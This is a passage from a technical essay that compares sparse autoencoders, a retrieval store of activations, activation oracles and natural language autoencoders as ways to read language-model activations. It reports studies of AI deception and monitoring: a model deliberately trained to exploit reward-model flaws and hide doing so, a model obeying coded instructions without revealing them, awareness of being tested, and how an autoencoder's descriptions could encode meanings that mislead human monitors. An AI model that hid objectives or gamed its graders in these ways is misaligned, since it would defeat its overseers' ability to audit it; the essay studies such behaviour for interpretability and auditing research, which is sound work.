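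HARP did better than the oracle on ordinary questions but worse on questions that asked about the user directly. The SAE fell to 58% on the direct questions, where guessing gives 50%. Cywiński and colleagues had scored 85% on ordinary questions and 87% on direct ones with an SAE. The language model that made their guesses also saw the replies, but it scored only 50 to 52% from the replies alone. They used layer 23 and considered 200 atoms per prompt, whereas Balasubramanian and Feizi used a layer near 32 and kept 20 labels.

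### From the scores to the argument

Only the concept discovery and secret word results therefore test a store of examples. The other results use the strongest of the four kinds of retrieval, in which a language model writes a contrast and runs it through the studied model. They support the claim that a known concept doesn't require a trained dictionary, but they provide little evidence about whether a dictionary is a database, because HARP produced them without using a database.

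In the two tests that do use the store, both methods rely on an external language model, GPT-4o-mini for HARP and GPT-5-nano for the SAE. HARP's model receives passages of the original text, while the SAE's model receives short labels that another model wrote earlier. Any information lost in the labelling puts the dictionary at a disadvantage. Giving the SAE's model the texts on which each atom is most active would remove this difference.

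Balasubramanian and Feizi built their store from different data than the SAE was trained on, so they did not compare a compressed collection with the same collection uncompressed. Except on the legal documents, this difference probably favoured the trained tools, which had much more data. That makes HARP's results on concept discovery more impressive.

Balasubramanian and Feizi's broadest conclusion is harder to support. They write in their abstract that the results suggest current training-based methods "do not yet extract insights beyond their training data". But the tests cover familiar things, such as a common noun, the user's gender or the subject of a bill, so a tool that also found something unfamiliar would not score higher for it. The two authors partly accept this, describing their results as a lower bound on what retrieval can do, not an upper bound on trained methods, and calling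 for benchmarks that retrieval alone cannot pass.

### Limits and related work

Balasubramanian and Feizi say that HARP's linear tools cannot express nonlinearly encoded concepts, computations that take several steps across layers, or conjunctions that no single direction can isolate. Suppose, for example, that a researcher wants texts that are both French and about Byzantium, and scores them with the sum of two perpendicular directions, f₁ + f₂. A text with both concepts at strength 1 scores 2, but so does a text with French at strength 2 and nothing about Byzantium. An SAE's separate coefficients would let the researcher require both concepts, if the dictionary has an atom for each. HARP could also find the two directions separately, but its detection procedure returns only one direction.

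No direct reply to HARP seems to have appeared yet. Better oracles may not change the comparison much. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, the number of layers the oracle reads and how it receives activations. They call the capability gains marginal, though their oracle was easier to use. They also warn that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle can reconstruct the input from the activation and answer from that text alone.

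A related experiment raises doubts about the value of reading activations. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic built CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests explanations by editing the prompts. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, they asked AI agents to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also make five queries to a tool that reads activations, such as an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. The tools did not improve the predictions. HARP's tests withhold the text, so any information in the activation is useful. A search that performs as well as an oracle there may still add nothing for someone who can read the conversation.

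## The case that a dictionary finds reusable parts

The strongest argument for dictionaries is that they can describe many combinations of features with few atoms. Suppose a model's activations on colour words encode one of ten colours, one of five languages and one of four grammatical roles. If each activation is the sum of one direction from each group, a dictionary needs 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 atoms to describe them all. The groups can combine in 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 ways, so a researcher who explains each new activation by its nearest stored neighbour needs at least 200 entries, one near each combination.

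The gap widens quickly as the number of concepts grows. A thousand concepts taken three at a time give 166,167,000 combinations, but a dictionary needs only 1,000 atoms. A store of 26 million activations, the size of HARP's, could cover at most 16% of those combinations, even if every entry had a different one. If four concepts are active at a time, the same store could cover at most 0.06%.

A store needs far fewer entries if partial matches are good enough. If the thousand concepts are split into two halves, any three concepts include at least two from the same half, and about 41,700 triples are enough to include every pair within one half. A store of about 83,000 well-chosen triples would therefore always have an entry that shares two of the query's three concepts. But that entry would also contain a concept that the query lacks, and that concept can't be identified from a single neighbour.

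### The limits of local methods

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, prove a more general version of the counting argument. They study learners that add up similarities to training examples:

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / σ²)

Each xᵢ is a training example, the learner chooses the weights αᵢ, and the sign of f(x) is the answer. An exemplar model that compares categories A and B has almost the same form, with a weight of +1 for members of A and −1 for members of B. Bengio and colleagues show that such a learner needs more examples the more often the correct answer changes, because a function built from k examples can change sign at most 2k times along any straight line.

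Their most extreme case is parity, where the learner has to determine whether a string of d binary digits has an even number of ones. If every point xᵢ must be a possible input, the learner needs at least 2^(d−1) points, or half of all inputs. For 20 digits, that is 524,288. But if training can place the points anywhere, not just on inputs, 21 are enough. A point on the line from all zeros to all ones is equally far from every input with the same number of ones, so the learner only has to distinguish 21 possible counts.

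But parity is unusually hard for these learners. Detecting one particular concept in an activation can be as simple as comparing an inner product with a threshold. The result is therefore evidence against a search that copies its neighbours' whole description, but not against one that uses the neighbours to estimate a concept's direction.

### Reading a mixture of concepts

When there are more concepts than dimensions, infinitely many weighted sums of their directions produce the same activation. A dictionary is useful only if a researcher can work out which sum is the right one. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that this is possible when few concepts are active. One method, basis pursuit, looks at every list of coefficients that reproduces the activation exactly and picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest total. With m concepts, at most k of them active,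 and suitable directions, basis pursuit finds the true coefficients if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times

k log(m/k)

A linear readout, which takes one inner product per concept, needs more. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of dimensions must then be at least a constant times

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. The first formula gives about 920 dimensions and the second about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096, which would be plenty for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one.

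These figures are rough because both set the unknown constants to 1. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, recovery began to work at about twice the first formula's value, which would be about 1,840 dimensions here. The figure of 20,000 is only an illustration, because the proof behind it requires the permitted error to exceed √5 · k^(3/2) / √m, which is 2.24 in this example. The coefficients lie between −1 and 1, so even a readout that always returned zero would be off by at most 1.

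The formulas also describe the worst case. In a more typical case, the million directions are random, the space has 4,096 dimensions, and the 100 active concepts have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Interference then adds an error of about 0.09 to each inner product. With a threshold of 0.4, a linear readout finds roughly 60 of the 100 concepts, along with about five false ones. It misses the weak concepts, and lowering the threshold to catch them would let in too many false ones.

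The 60 strongest concepts cause about 94% of the squared interference. Fitting and subtracting them reduces the error to about 0.02, so the threshold can drop to 0.1 and roughly 30 more, weaker concepts become detectable. Matching pursuit and HARP work in a similar way.

A standard SAE lacks this step because its encoder is only a linear readout with an offset and an activation function. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that these two additions do not significantly increase the number of concepts a linear readout can handle. The favourable bound of 920 dimensions therefore supports sparse coding with a good dictionary, but not the encoder that most SAEs use.

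### When the data determine the dictionary

Compressed sensing assumes that the researcher already has the right dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat learning the dictionary as a separate problem, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which the data allow only one solution.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives two conditions under which the original dictionary can be recovered from data. First, its directions must satisfy the spark condition, which says that two different sparse lists of coefficients never produce the same activation. The five overlapping directions in the earlier pentagon example fail this test. Second, the data must be varied enough, and drawing k + 1 random examples of every combination of k concepts is enough. Then, with probability 1, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs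 all the examples using k atoms for each must be the original, apart from the order and scaling of its atoms.

This guarantee does little to support the counting argument. For a thousand concepts taken three at a time, it requires four examples of each combination, or about 665 million in total, so a store of those examples would already contain every combination.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that far fewer combinations can be enough. Suppose the thousand concepts form a circle and we use only sets of three neighbours, such as {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. Each concept is then the only one shared by all the sets that contain it, as concept 3 is in these examples. These 1,000 combinations determine the dictionary, which can then describe the other 166,166,000, while plain lookup would have no exact match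 for any of them.

The drawback of Garfinkle and Hillar's proof is that it uses more than 332 million examples of each combination to rule out every other way of dividing the examples among sets of atoms. Fewer may be enough, so this number is a poor guide to how much data a real dictionary needs.

A unique solution helps only if training finds it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one SAE training algorithm recovers all the true features, even when they outnumber the dimensions, provided the data follow a particular statistical model. Real activations may not follow that model.

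### An example with three concepts

A small example shows what lookup and training can each get from the same data. It uses the same split as Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments with withheld combinations. Concepts 1, 2 and 3 have perpendicular directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, each of length 1. The store holds two activations, f₁ + f₂ and f₂ + f₃, and the query is f₁ + f₃.

Both stored activations have a cosine of 0.5 with the query, so neither is the better match. They share concept 2, which the query lacks, so a reader who looks for a common theme in their texts would wrongly attribute concept 2 to the query. Removing the direction of their average from the query does not help, because both entries have an inner product of zero with what remains, and the search can match neither.

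A dictionary with the atoms f₁, f₂ and f₃ gives the query the correct coefficients of 1, 0 and 1. But training could not learn that dictionary from these two activations. None of the three directions lies in the plane through the two activations and the origin, so the data contain no evidence of them. The sparsity penalty also favours a single atom pointing along f₁ + f₂, which represents that activation with one coefficient of 1.41, over the correct atoms, whose coefficients add up to 2. The dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore copies the store, with one atom for each activation, and fails in the same way, capturing only a third of the query's squared length.

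Both methods improve once the strengths vary. If the store holds many activations of each kind, with every concept's strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, some will be nearly pure cases of concept 1, such as 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₂, which has a cosine of 0.99 with f₁. Its cosine with the query is 0.70, compared with 0.5 for an equal mixture, so near-pure cases of concepts 1 and 3 now rank first. If the searcher removes the direction of 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₂ from the query, the remainder has a cosine of 0.98 with 0.1f₂ + 0.9f₃. The searcher has then found both concepts, although the store contains no example of them together.

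The same entries help the dictionary. The sparsity penalty pulls the atom for concept 1 towards f₂, because an atom between f₁ and f₂ lowers the sum of the coefficients. But such an atom cannot reconstruct the near-pure cases accurately, since an SAE's coefficients cannot be negative. If the penalty is small, the near-pure cases therefore keep the atom close to f₁.

The counting argument therefore rules out plain lookup, but not lookup with subtraction. A searcher who can subtract one entry from another needs only enough entries to estimate each concept's direction, not an entry for every combination.

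But near-pure cases become rare when many concepts are active. With two active concepts, a given one is at least nine times as strong as the other in one entry out of 18. With three, it is at least nine times as strong as each of the others in one out of 243, and with ten, in about one out of 3.9 billion. The searcher then has to average many entries in which the other concepts vary. Training may have an advantage because it fits all the examples together instead of working from a few neighbours at a time. None of these theorems compares the two approaches, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

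### Atoms that recur

If activations are made of reusable parts, separately trained dictionaries should find many of the same ones. This has been a weak point for SAEs, since even two that differ only in their random starting values learn partly different atoms. Broad atoms also often split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that reusable parts are compatible with these findings. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and has room for only a few words. The single word "sidewalktree" would save space until the person had to describe a tree alone. That would take a second word meaning "no sidewalk", and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have taken no more space. They prove that a dictionary too small for all the concepts still recovers the most common ones if training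 brings it close enough to the best possible reconstruction. The proof assumes that no two concepts always occur together and that their strengths vary over their whole range, so it also relies on data that include near-pure cases.

To test the theory, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on embeddings of 90 million texts, using two embedding models. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained 16,384-atom dictionaries on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

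The larger dictionaries also separated some meanings that a smaller one had combined in a single atom. One atom in a dictionary of size 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate atoms for the films and the electrical devices.

These results are good evidence that SAEs find something stable in the data, but weaker evidence that the stable things are parts, because averages of common groups of texts might also recur across dictionaries. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, since they must be perpendicular to each other and depend on the overall mix of texts. The experiments also used embeddings of whole texts, whereas most SAEs in interpretability research work on the activations of single tokens.

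### Finding texts by their properties

Reusable parts should also let a researcher select one property of a text and ignore the rest. Jiang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) by searching for texts with a given tone, format or style of reasoning. They passed each text through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and applied an SAE with 65,536 atoms to its activations. Within each text, they kept each atom's highest coefficient on any token. For each query, they found atoms with similar labels, optionally reranked them with a language model, and scored each text by a weighted sum of the atoms' coefficients.

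The test covered six collections of 10,000 texts each, including chatbot responses, reasoning traces, biology abstracts and short stories. Each collection had 30 to 50 queries, and a language model judged which texts were relevant. The competing methods used embeddings from OpenAI, Google and Qwen, and keyword search. In some versions, a language model first expanded the query into up to 20 phrases that a matching text might contain.

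On most collections, the SAE method ranked the relevant texts as high as the other methods did, or higher. It did best on text related to language models, which resembled its training data. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an embedding search returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE search returned a French text that repeated itself. But combining the SAE's ranking with the best embedding method's ranking worked better than either alone, so the embeddings captured something that the selected atoms missed.

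Jiang and colleagues also used selected atoms to group 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time. When they used only the 500 atoms whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups reflected how the solutions were written, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". A language model given only descriptions of the three groups assigned between 55% and 75% of the texts to their original group, compared with 33% expected by chance.

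The atoms did not separate concepts as cleanly as the counting argument requires. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the same project, reports that 537 atoms had the same label, "Offensive request from the user". Some of these labels may be inaccurate, but the search also did poorly when its weighting relied almost entirely on the best-matching atom, partly because most atoms were narrower than any query. A dictionary that needs many atoms for one concept loses some of its advantage over a store.

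None of the competing methods stored Llama's own activations, and the embeddings are a poor substitute for them. They come from other models, trained mainly to match texts by meaning, and they compress a whole text into one vector. The SAE method could pick up a property from a single token. Nick and Lily suggest that this may explain its larger lead on long reasoning traces, where one vector could lose a property that appears only briefly. A store of activations with an entry for every token would have the same advantage.

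Tests on labelled data also suggest that the useful information was already in the activations. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues note that an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activation it came from. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks where classifiers trained on SAE coefficients did no better than classifiers trained on the activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same on eight text-classification datasets with a small model, Pythia-70M, where both kinds of classifier averaged 92.21% accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, the classifiers trained on SAE coefficients did slightly worse, at 94.63% against 95.62%.

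Those classifiers learned from labelled examples, while Jiang and colleagues had only a description of the property, which they turned into directions using the dictionary's labels. Balasubramanian and Feizi's detection method also turns a description into a direction without labelled examples, using sentences that a language model writes. For the query about loops, it could contrast repetitive passages with ordinary ones and rank the 10,000 texts by the resulting direction. Jiang and colleagues' results show that Llama's activations, read through a dictionary, can outperform embeddings at this kind of search, but not whether the dictionary would outperform this simpler method.

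## The case for decoders that describe activations in words

A dictionary describes an activation as a weighted list of labelled atoms. An activation decoder writes sentences, which can also express how concepts relate. If a model is talking to someone who is pretending to be a doctor, a dictionary might have active atoms for "doctor" and "pretending", but the list would not show who is pretending to be what. But a language model can write a plausible sentence from very little evidence, so it is hard to know how much of a decoder's description comes from the activation.

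### Three ways to train a decoder

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. They gave a model a system prompt (instructions that come before a conversation), such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and collected its activations. They then trained a decoder to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations. This training rewards answers that agree with the system prompt, so a decoder can do well by inferring the prompt.

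For their activation oracles, Karvonen and colleagues kept these questions and added two kinds of task. One consists of yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. The other needs no labels: the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation h at that token becomes

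h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation that the oracle has to interpret. The formula gives v the same length as h, so the oracle receives its direction but not its length. Training used about a million examples and took ten GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description z of an activation h, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation R(z). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the average of

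‖h − R(z)‖²

after scaling every activation to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to the best reconstructions. Simply starting from two copies of the studied model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text. The reconstructions then explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took 16 GPUs a day and a half.

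This objective rewards any text that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will read the descriptions correctly. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "Paris" and "Tokyo" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every reconstruction would stay the same, but a human reader would be wrong about both cities.

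In practice, false claims seem to be a bigger problem than private codes of this sort. Denamganaï found that a reconstructor from a different model family could use the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations about as well as the one trained alongside the verbalizer, although Gemma's descriptions showed some private conventions. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner began the training with implausible descriptions. The resulting autoencoder explained almost as much variance as the standard one (68% against 70%), but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard one.

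### Tasks and models absent from training

The best argument that decoders learn something general is that they work on models they were not trained to read. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, yet the oracles could identify information that fine-tuning had added, including the secret words in the guessing game. Another test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to follow coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle identified 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations.

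In a test called PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. They gave a model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food, which the sentence does not mention. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models that had not been trained to read activations. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the activations may not contain much more information. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the biographies correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

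The variety of the training tasks also mattered. When Karvonen and colleagues kept the number of examples at 400,000 but used 60% of them for predicting nearby tokens, most scores improved, although the oracle saw fewer questions and answers. This suggests that the oracle learned to interpret activations and not just to answer certain questions. But answering new questions is not an advantage over a store, since a language model can be asked any question about the texts that a search returns. A store may also be able to recover facts missing from the input, as HARP found almost as many secret words as the oracle did. PersonaQA would be a harder test of retrieval, but Balasubramanian and Feizi did not include it.

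Natural language autoencoders can describe vectors that were not in their training data. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", then had the autoencoders describe the results. Across four models, 80–87% of the descriptions named the word that completes the analogy, and almost none named the subtracted word. But nearest-neighbour search is the usual way to solve such analogies with word vectors, so a store of activations for the individual words might do just as well.

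They also subtracted the original model's activations from a fine-tuned model's. The autoencoders recovered most of the secret words from these differences, often at tokens before the user's message, so an auditor would not need to find a prompt that makes the model use its secret. Further training on differences from six fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of descriptions that named the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% on versions the autoencoder had not seen. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

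The advantage of training is less clear in comparisons with an untrained method. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had an auditing agent work out what fine-tuning had taught three models, such as to give risky financial advice. The table shows the agent's average grades on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation difference lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
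| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Questions to the models only | 1.80 |

The activation difference lens needs no training. It works partly by adding the difference to the model's own activations and examining what the model then writes. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of this audit, the lens and the oracle tied.

Decoders also stop working if fine-tuning changes a model too much. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B worked on lightly fine-tuned versions but was useless on a coding version trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens. A store has the same weakness, but a researcher can rebuild it by running the documents through the new model.

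### A hidden objective

The strongest case for decoders over retrieval comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a deliberately misaligned model. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented research about 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

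An auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in its graders, and agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained the autoencoder and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented research. The SAE had atoms for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In an earlier audit by Bricken and colleagues, agents using SAEs succeeded only when the SAE had been trained on the invented research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that SAEs may essentially be a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents.

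A store built from the same general text would also lack the invented research. But the autoencoder had the research in its weights, because both of its halves began as copies of the misaligned model. Its training may have taught it to express information already in its weights when an activation made it relevant. A fair test of retrieval would let the misaligned model read the texts that a search returns. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model described specific habits but did not mention reward models.

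Autoencoders can also reveal things that researchers had not thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. In one such case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. A search of stored activations might also have turned up Russian texts, but the researchers did not try one.

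### Text inversion

Decoders may succeed on many of these tests by text inversion, which means reconstructing the input text and answering only from that. In 2025, Li and colleagues asked whether decoders convey privileged information, meaning information about a model that its input does not already provide. They introduced PersonaQA to test this, and Karvonen and colleagues report that LatentQA decoders did not do significantly better than chance on it. According to Denamganaï, Li and colleagues also found that the input text alone was enough to solve existing benchmarks, and that decoders often reported their own knowledge instead of the studied model's.

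Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, deliberately used text inversion, training one model to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. A separate model then answered questions about the original text using only the reconstruction. For activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.61 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.475 for LatentQA and 0.423 for an activation oracle, both trained on the same texts. The comparison somewhat favours inversion, because the language model that graded the answers had also provided the reward during training. Between 28% and 37% of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. Even so, a decoder that answers questions directly has no clear advantage when the answers are in the text.

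A store could also be used in this two-step method, with the texts of the nearest neighbours replacing the reconstruction. It could probably match an inverter on the general subject of a text, but details are harder. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, held on March 9, 2002, and hosted by Carl Reiner. Unless the store contains a text about that ceremony, its nearest neighbours will probably describe other ceremonies with other hosts. An inverter that gets the details right has written a sentence it never saw in training. So although text inversion is a good reason to doubt that decoders reveal a model's private reasoning, it gives little reason to think of them as databases.

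Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their autoencoders can't simply copy the input, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and many of the training texts were longer. The descriptions do sometimes quote sentences word for word. Denamganaï cites Anurin's finding that the released autoencoders mostly summarize their input.

### Questions about what comes next

Bauer and colleagues tried to create questions that text inversion cannot answer. They used reasoning traces, the steps that a model writes out before its final answer. A language model split each trace in two and wrote a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the activations on that text. They then trained oracles to answer these questions from those activations.

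They also released AObench, a set of eleven tests. One involves predicting whether a model is about to revise its reasoning, and another checks whether the oracle's answers differ for identical tokens that follow different texts. On a scale adjusted so that guessing scores 0, Karvonen and colleagues' training method scored 0.244. Replacing the LatentQA questions with the new ones raised this to 0.310, the largest single improvement. Reading five neighbouring layers, training on text that the studied model had written, and doubling the strength of the added activations brought the score to 0.435.

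The amount of input also made a large difference. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50. With 50 activations, the oracle did better than the studied model, which answered the same question after reading the full text. This is some evidence that the activations gave the oracle information that was hard to get from the text. However, a model they trained on the same tasks with text in place of activations performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and do not regard it as strong evidence.

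Retrieval may also be able to answer questions about later text. Each entry in the HARP store includes the text before and after its token, so a search can return what came next in similar cases. If a store contained the model's own reasoning traces, and most neighbours of an activation came just before a phrase like "wait, that's wrong", the searcher could predict a revision without training anything.

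### Facts that only an activation can supply

Denamganaï works out when an activation can provide more than the transcript, the text that the model has processed so far. Let Y stand for whether some statement is true, T for the transcript, h for an activation and Z for a decoder's description of it. If the transcript settles whether the statement is true, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

where I(Y; X) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The model computes h from the transcript, and the decoder writes Z from h, so neither step can add information about the statement. The same limit applies to the neighbours that a search returns, because the search also starts from h. A description might still make a fact easier to find than it was in a long transcript.

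An activation can provide more information than the transcript when the answer depends on the model's weights. Some of this information comes from training, such as a secret word or Maria Silva's favourite food. Some concerns how the model processed its input, such as whether a hint changed its answer. Someone who knew the weights could in principle calculate all of this from the transcript, but an auditor usually cannot.

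Denamganaï first tested statements that the transcript does settle. A language model wrote a short, true account of each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, along with up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims. A second language model then had to pick the true account from either the transcript or an autoencoder's description of one activation. Its gain was

(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s is the share of false accounts that the true one beats, and s₀ is the same share when the judge reads material from another conversation. With the descriptions, s was 0.615 and s₀ was 0.563, a gain of 12%. With the transcript, the gain was 99.7%. For Gemma 3 12B, the descriptions gave a gain of 26%, and an activation oracle's answers gave 19%, although the oracle received only a general request to describe the text.

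The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. When the false accounts described other conversations, the true one beat 86% of them. The common theme of ten stored neighbours would probably also identify the subject but not the details, so a store might do equally well on both tests.

A second experiment tested whether descriptions of activations reveal when a hint caused a model's answer, which the transcript does not show. Models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, for example that a Stanford professor had indicated answer D. Sometimes the model chose the hinted answer only because of the hint, and sometimes it would have chosen that answer anyway. The transcripts look alike, and the two cases can be told apart only by running the model without the hint. A linear probe, which is a direction and a threshold fitted to labelled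 activations, distinguished them with an AUROC of about 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint, and no method that relied on the descriptions had a gain above 8%.

The activations therefore contained the information, but the descriptions omitted it. This is probably because the hint's effect accounts for little of an activation's variance, so describing it would hardly improve the reconstruction. A search of ordinary web text would probably fail in the same way and return passages about the question's subject. A store of labelled cases could do better, because a difference of average activations can use the same labels as the probe. These results come from one token position per prompt and one released autoencoder for each model.

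Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more encouraging result on whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognizes that someone is testing it. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. Text inversion could explain part of this, since a decoder that reconstructs an exam question can infer from the question that it comes from a test. It is less likely to explain why the descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers added a direction for "being tested" to the model's activations, and less often when they subtracted it. But they had obtained the direction by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a matched prompt, so a searcher who compared activations with it could presumably detect the change too.

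### Invented details and vague answers

In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued that current activation oracles are hard to use. They found that the oracles invent details, give vague answers and perform close to chance on some safety tasks, such as detecting when a model is flattering the user. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) report in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that about half of the free-text answers in that study were too generic to check.

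Bauer and colleagues replied that some of the near-chance scores came from the choice of threshold. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which gives an accuracy of 50% when half the correct answers are "Yes". But they can still assign a higher probability to "Yes" when it is correct. On a flattery test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. The choice of threshold doesn't explain vague answers to open questions. Bauer and colleagues' new training method raised the score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

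An oracle's answer also gives little indication of whether it is wrong. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found accuracies between 17% and 65%. The oracles' stated confidence was uninformative. In one example, it was 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Asking the same question twenty times was more informative, since 75% of the samples agreed on the correct answer and only 10% on the incorrect one. Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, which raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left an answer for only a fifth of the cases.

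Natural language autoencoders invent details too, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more training did not reduce how often they did so. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. A reader of retrieved texts could make a similar mistake by attributing a neighbour's details to the query. But a store returns real documents, so anyone can check where a detail came from.

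Decoders have not yet shown an advantage over linear probes on narrow tasks. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles specifically for a set of difficult questions about reasoning traces, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them. If a researcher already has a question and labelled examples, a linear probe's single direction may therefore be enough. Decoders are more useful for open-ended questions, but their answers to those questions are also the hardest to check.

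### Blind spots after fine-tuning

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that an oracle trained on a fine-tuned model's own activations can be worse at reading that model than an oracle trained on the original model. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five secret words, then trained a separate oracle on each copy, using the same training tasks for every oracle. For copies fine-tuned only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word named it 35%.

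The oracles still represented the missing word internally, where linear probes could find it. Undoing training's changes to a group of middle layers partly restored the oracle's ability to name it. The blind spot depended on the word, not the model under study. When Bersia and Gaintseva tested a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the other oracle did the reverse.

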